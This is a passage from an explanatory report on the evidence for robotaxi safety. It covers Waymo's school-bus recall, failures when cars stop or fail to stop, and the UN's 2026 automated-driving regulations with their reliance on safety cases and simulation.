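All of these figures come from Waymo. Outsiders can check some of the data, because the company has to report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order. A fair human crash rate for comparison is harder to establish, because it has to cover the same streets, hours and weather and allow for the minor crashes that people never report. A national average would make a fleet that avoids snow and country roads look safer than it is.

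Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to affect the results. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had two. The reduction is 90%, but the 95% range for the true reduction runs from about 64% to 99%. Even a 64% reduction would be a large improvement on human driving, and chance alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for the robotaxis' better record, though it could easily explain a difference between reductions of 91% and 95%.

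Deaths provide much less evidence. At the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.5 deaths in 230 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have an 8% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record with no deaths would not be enough. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles without one.

Crash totals can also miss a specific fault. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. No car hit anyone, so these events do not appear in the crash statistics.

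### Cars that drove past school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it. The car turned across the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued along its other side past the extended stop arm.

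Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of a defect. The driving system had long included a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that used a different method to predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way.

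The feature had not changed, but it had started to receive different predictions. A developer who tested the new prediction method alone could have found it more accurate than the old one and missed the effect on school buses. An update to one part of a driving system can therefore undermine test results for the rest.

The new software was in wide use by mid-September. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then went past it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems that already had the new software. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

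Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations using video from cameras on its buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

The district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five of the violations had happened since the company's letter of 5 November. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether the company planned to stop during those hours, whether it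 had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the five violations occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software. However, Waymo installed the update gradually, and the last cars did not receive it until 17 November, so some or all of the violations could have involved cars still running the old version. The violations are good evidence that the cars were still a danger in November, but weak evidence that the update had failed.

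### Whether the correction worked

The later reports are more serious. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The regulator wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Gradual installation of the remedy cannot explain those incidents.

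The update may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query opened. If incidents had continued at only a third of their earlier weekly rate, most would still have come after the update.

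But Waymo's defence makes this explanation harder to accept. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the company told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped around then, the later ones fell within about 12 weeks of school. To outnumber those of the nine weeks before the November correction, they must have continued at more than three quarters of the earlier rate. The correction would then have achieved fairly little, and most of the improvement would have come from something Waymo did later.

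This calculation treats citations and incidents as the same thing, but a car can pass a bus without a camera or police officer recording it. NHTSA's investigators may find that the later incidents had several causes, or that the correction worked for one kind of encounter but not another.

Waymo wrote in the recall report that it installed the corrected software "following successful validation", but didn't give the method. It could have used simulation, replayed recordings, track tests or a combination of these, so the case can't be used as an example of a simulator giving false confidence. It does show that a company can judge a correction successful and still see further violations.

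In early December, after the correction, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars to collect data on what it called "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it still lacked some of this data. If the cars had trouble recognising some buses' lights, changing how they responded to lights they did recognise would not have been enough.

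Nobody has published the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the violations. Nineteen violations would be alarming in 1,000 encounters, but only about one in 5,000 if there were 100,000 encounters. Waymo said after the update that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but checking it would require the number of encounters for both.

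### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented incident after the correction involved a human error. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended.

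In this case the car had stopped correctly and sent the right query, so a test of the driving software alone might have recorded a success. If a car requests help with one bus in 50 and assistants answer wrongly one time in 100, the cars would illegally pass one bus in 5,000 even with perfect software. To find this failure in advance, a company has to test the assistants too, with the images and time limits they have at work.

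A safety filter would have had the same difficulty. An engineer can add the constraint that the car must not pass a school bus while its signals are active, but the filter needs to know whether they are active, which was the information the car was requesting. The filter could treat an uncertain signal as active and make the car wait, but a person would still need to be able to overrule it, or the car might stay behind a parked bus for hours.

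Five other vehicles, none identified as driverless, also passed the bus that morning. How well a robotaxi compares with human drivers therefore depends heavily on which drivers are used as the benchmark. A robotaxi that passes fewer buses than the average driver in Austin may still break the law far more often than a careful driver would.

### When stopping is not safe

Most of the backup controllers in the earlier sections stop the car, and the industry relies on the same approach. The NTSB notes that Level 4 driving systems, such as Waymo's, must manage their own failures and stop safely without a driver's help. The proofs assume that a stopped car is safe, but on a real road its safety depends on other road users.

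During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark and blocked the streets. The HeadTopics article reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that Waymo shut down its service. Each stalled car met the constraints of a typical safety filter, since it was stationary and hit nothing, but those constraints do not cover blocking an ambulance.

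The cars also stopped for the same reason at the same time. A small recovery crew could deal with independent breakdowns one by one, but a power cut disrupts every car in the area at once. Remote assistance has the same problem. If 300 cars each request help every five minutes and each answer takes half a minute, the company needs 30 assistants working without a break, although two might be enough on an ordinary day. Proofs about a single car and simulations with one robotaxi do not account for this simultaneous demand.

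Braking itself can injure people. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 15 metres per second mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The robotaxi stops after 14 metres, and the other car hits it at about 11.5 metres per second, or 41 kilometres per hour. If the robotaxi had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the cars would have come no closer than 9 metres. A backup controller that brakes gently therefore protects the people behind but lengthens the robotaxi's stopping distance.

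Moving to a better place to stop has its own risks. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a collision. But the pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about six metres.

In other cases Waymo's cars failed to stop when they should have. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. In San Antonio, an empty car detected water that might be too deep and drove into it. Neither stopping nor driving on can serve as a backup everywhere, because a car that stops in a fast lane could be hit from behind and one that drives on could enter deep water.

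Waymo's first response was to drive less, the same choice as restricting the simulated car to dry roads. By 20 April 2026, it had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps but was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's recall acknowledgement (2026).

In July 2026, the company filed another recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this partly to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the school-bus defect, the cars similarly put clearing the way for a priority vehicle above waiting. In both cases, one reasonable rule overrode another. The same problem arises in the proofs, where several constraints are useful only if a single input can satisfy all of them. If no input can, someone has to decide in advance which constraint to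 relax.

There appears to be no public document showing that a commercial driving system uses a predictive safety filter like those in the earlier sections. Companies publish little about their designs, so some may use one. The service records of robotaxis therefore can't be counted as evidence for or against such filters.

### The UN rules of June 2026

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator learned of the school-bus defect only after cars had begun to pass buses. In many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which are meant to work under both systems.

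There are two regulations with the same technical content, because two international agreements govern vehicle rules:

- The UN Regulation belongs to an agreement of 1958. If one member country approves a vehicle, the others accept the approval without further checks. More than half of the 62 members took part in the vote, and they agreed unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026).
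- The Global Technical Regulation belongs to an agreement of 1998, which the United States, Canada and China have joined. It provides no mutual recognition. Each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law.

Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three countries abstained, according to the meeting records in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The forum established the regulation the same day, but it does not directly affect drivers until governments act on it.

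The UN Regulation was not yet in force in November 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to take effect in about a month, which was too early. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 members six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object.

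Both regulations ask the manufacturer to argue that its vehicle is safe and to support the argument with evidence. The law firm Sidley describes the main parts of the draft in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*:

- A *safety management system* is the set of procedures by which the company controls risk, from the first design to the last vehicle on the road. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
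- The *safety case* sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. It has to identify the hazards and show how the manufacturer has dealt with them.
- The *operational design domain* lists the conditions the system is built for, such as types of road, speed limits, weather and lighting.
- Testing combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.
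- *In-service monitoring and reporting* requires the manufacturer to watch how its vehicles behave after they go on sale, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.
- A data recorder stores what the driving system did, in a standard format that others can read.

Under these rules, Waymo would have had to provide more than a statement that its validation had succeeded. An authority could have asked which tests the company ran, with which buses, and what the results were. It could also have requested the missing number of encounters through in-service reporting. Nobody can say whether this would have prevented the later violations. Waymo already did much of what the rules demand, since it found the first event through its own monitoring and identified the cause within weeks.

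The rules also leave open what counts as a hazard. People draw up the list of hazards in discussions, and a safety case is only as complete as that list. At a meeting in May 2026, for example, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of other road users should include animals. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a driving system would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision.

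### When a simulator counts as evidence

Because of the reality gap, the regulations accept simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that its tools are credible. A June 2026 amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning all the programs that produce a simulated result, including the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the traffic.

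A manufacturer could state that the GoMentum Station simulator's scope includes choosing which cases to test on the track, but not predicting the real car's distance from a pedestrian.

A simulator's accuracy depends on the question, so a general statement that it is accurate would be of little use. A simulator that models braking well and camera images poorly can support a claim about stopping distance, but it can't show that the car will recognise a stop arm in low sun. A credible simulation of the school buses would have needed the light patterns of different buses as well as the rules for what the car does when it sees them.

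Officials have not settled how demanding the check should be. They are also considering whether other vehicle regulations should allow simulation as an alternative to physical tests, and the new rules are one possible model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open questions at a workshop on this included levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainties and safety margins, and what qualifications authorities and testing services need. The question of qualifications could matter most, because a manufacturer may have hundreds of engineers who know its simulator, while the authority may have a few people who are seeing it for the first time.

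An accompanying guidance document presents the text of the rules with explanations and examples, including for the credibility of simulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a draft version, with a revision due in September 2026. Much of what the rules mean in practice will depend on documents like this and on the first few approvals.

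### Few fixed pass marks

A traditional vehicle standard prescribes a test and a result, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed. The new rules contain few such requirements. They require the system to drive without causing a collision and to try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid, but Sidley finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Overall, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

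The main argument for this approach is that no list of tests could cover everything a car meets on the road. Manufacturers would also design cars to pass the listed tests. A car could pass every prescribed test with a pedestrian and still fail when one hesitates halfway across, as the car at GoMentum Station did. A test that suits a taxi in a warm city may also be pointless for a truck on a motorway. The industry's associations welcomed the safety case because it leaves room for new technology. Their interest in flexible rules doesn't invalidate the argument.

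Fixed tests can also easily miss rare failures. Suppose a regulation required a car to stop correctly for a school bus ten times in a row. A car that fails to stop for one bus in 20 would have a 60% chance of passing this test. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 50 would take the 149 runs without a failure calculated earlier.

A safety standard without numerical limits is hard to enforce. "Unreasonable risk" has no agreed value, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, other countries have to accept the approval of even the most lenient authority. The manufacturer also writes the argument, chooses most of the evidence and knows far more about the system than the people who review it. US law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, so manufacturers know what they must meet and courts have a test to apply. Sidley considers it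 almost certain that the United States will not adopt the UN text as it stands.

Richard Damm, chair of the group that drafted the rules, denies that they compromise safety. Whether they do will depend on how strictly authorities use their power to ask for more evidence. China is writing a national regulation that builds on the UN text and adds more detailed provisions.

The two approaches can be combined, as the school-bus case suggests. A safety case is the better tool for hazards that nobody can list in advance. But the law already defines precisely when a car must stay behind a stopped school bus, and a test track can reproduce that situation with a few buses. Regulators could require a manufacturer to repeat such a test, with the remote assistants on duty, after every update that changes how the car predicts or responds to other road users. Passing would show little about rare failures,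 but regulators could keep a car that failed off the road until the cause was found.
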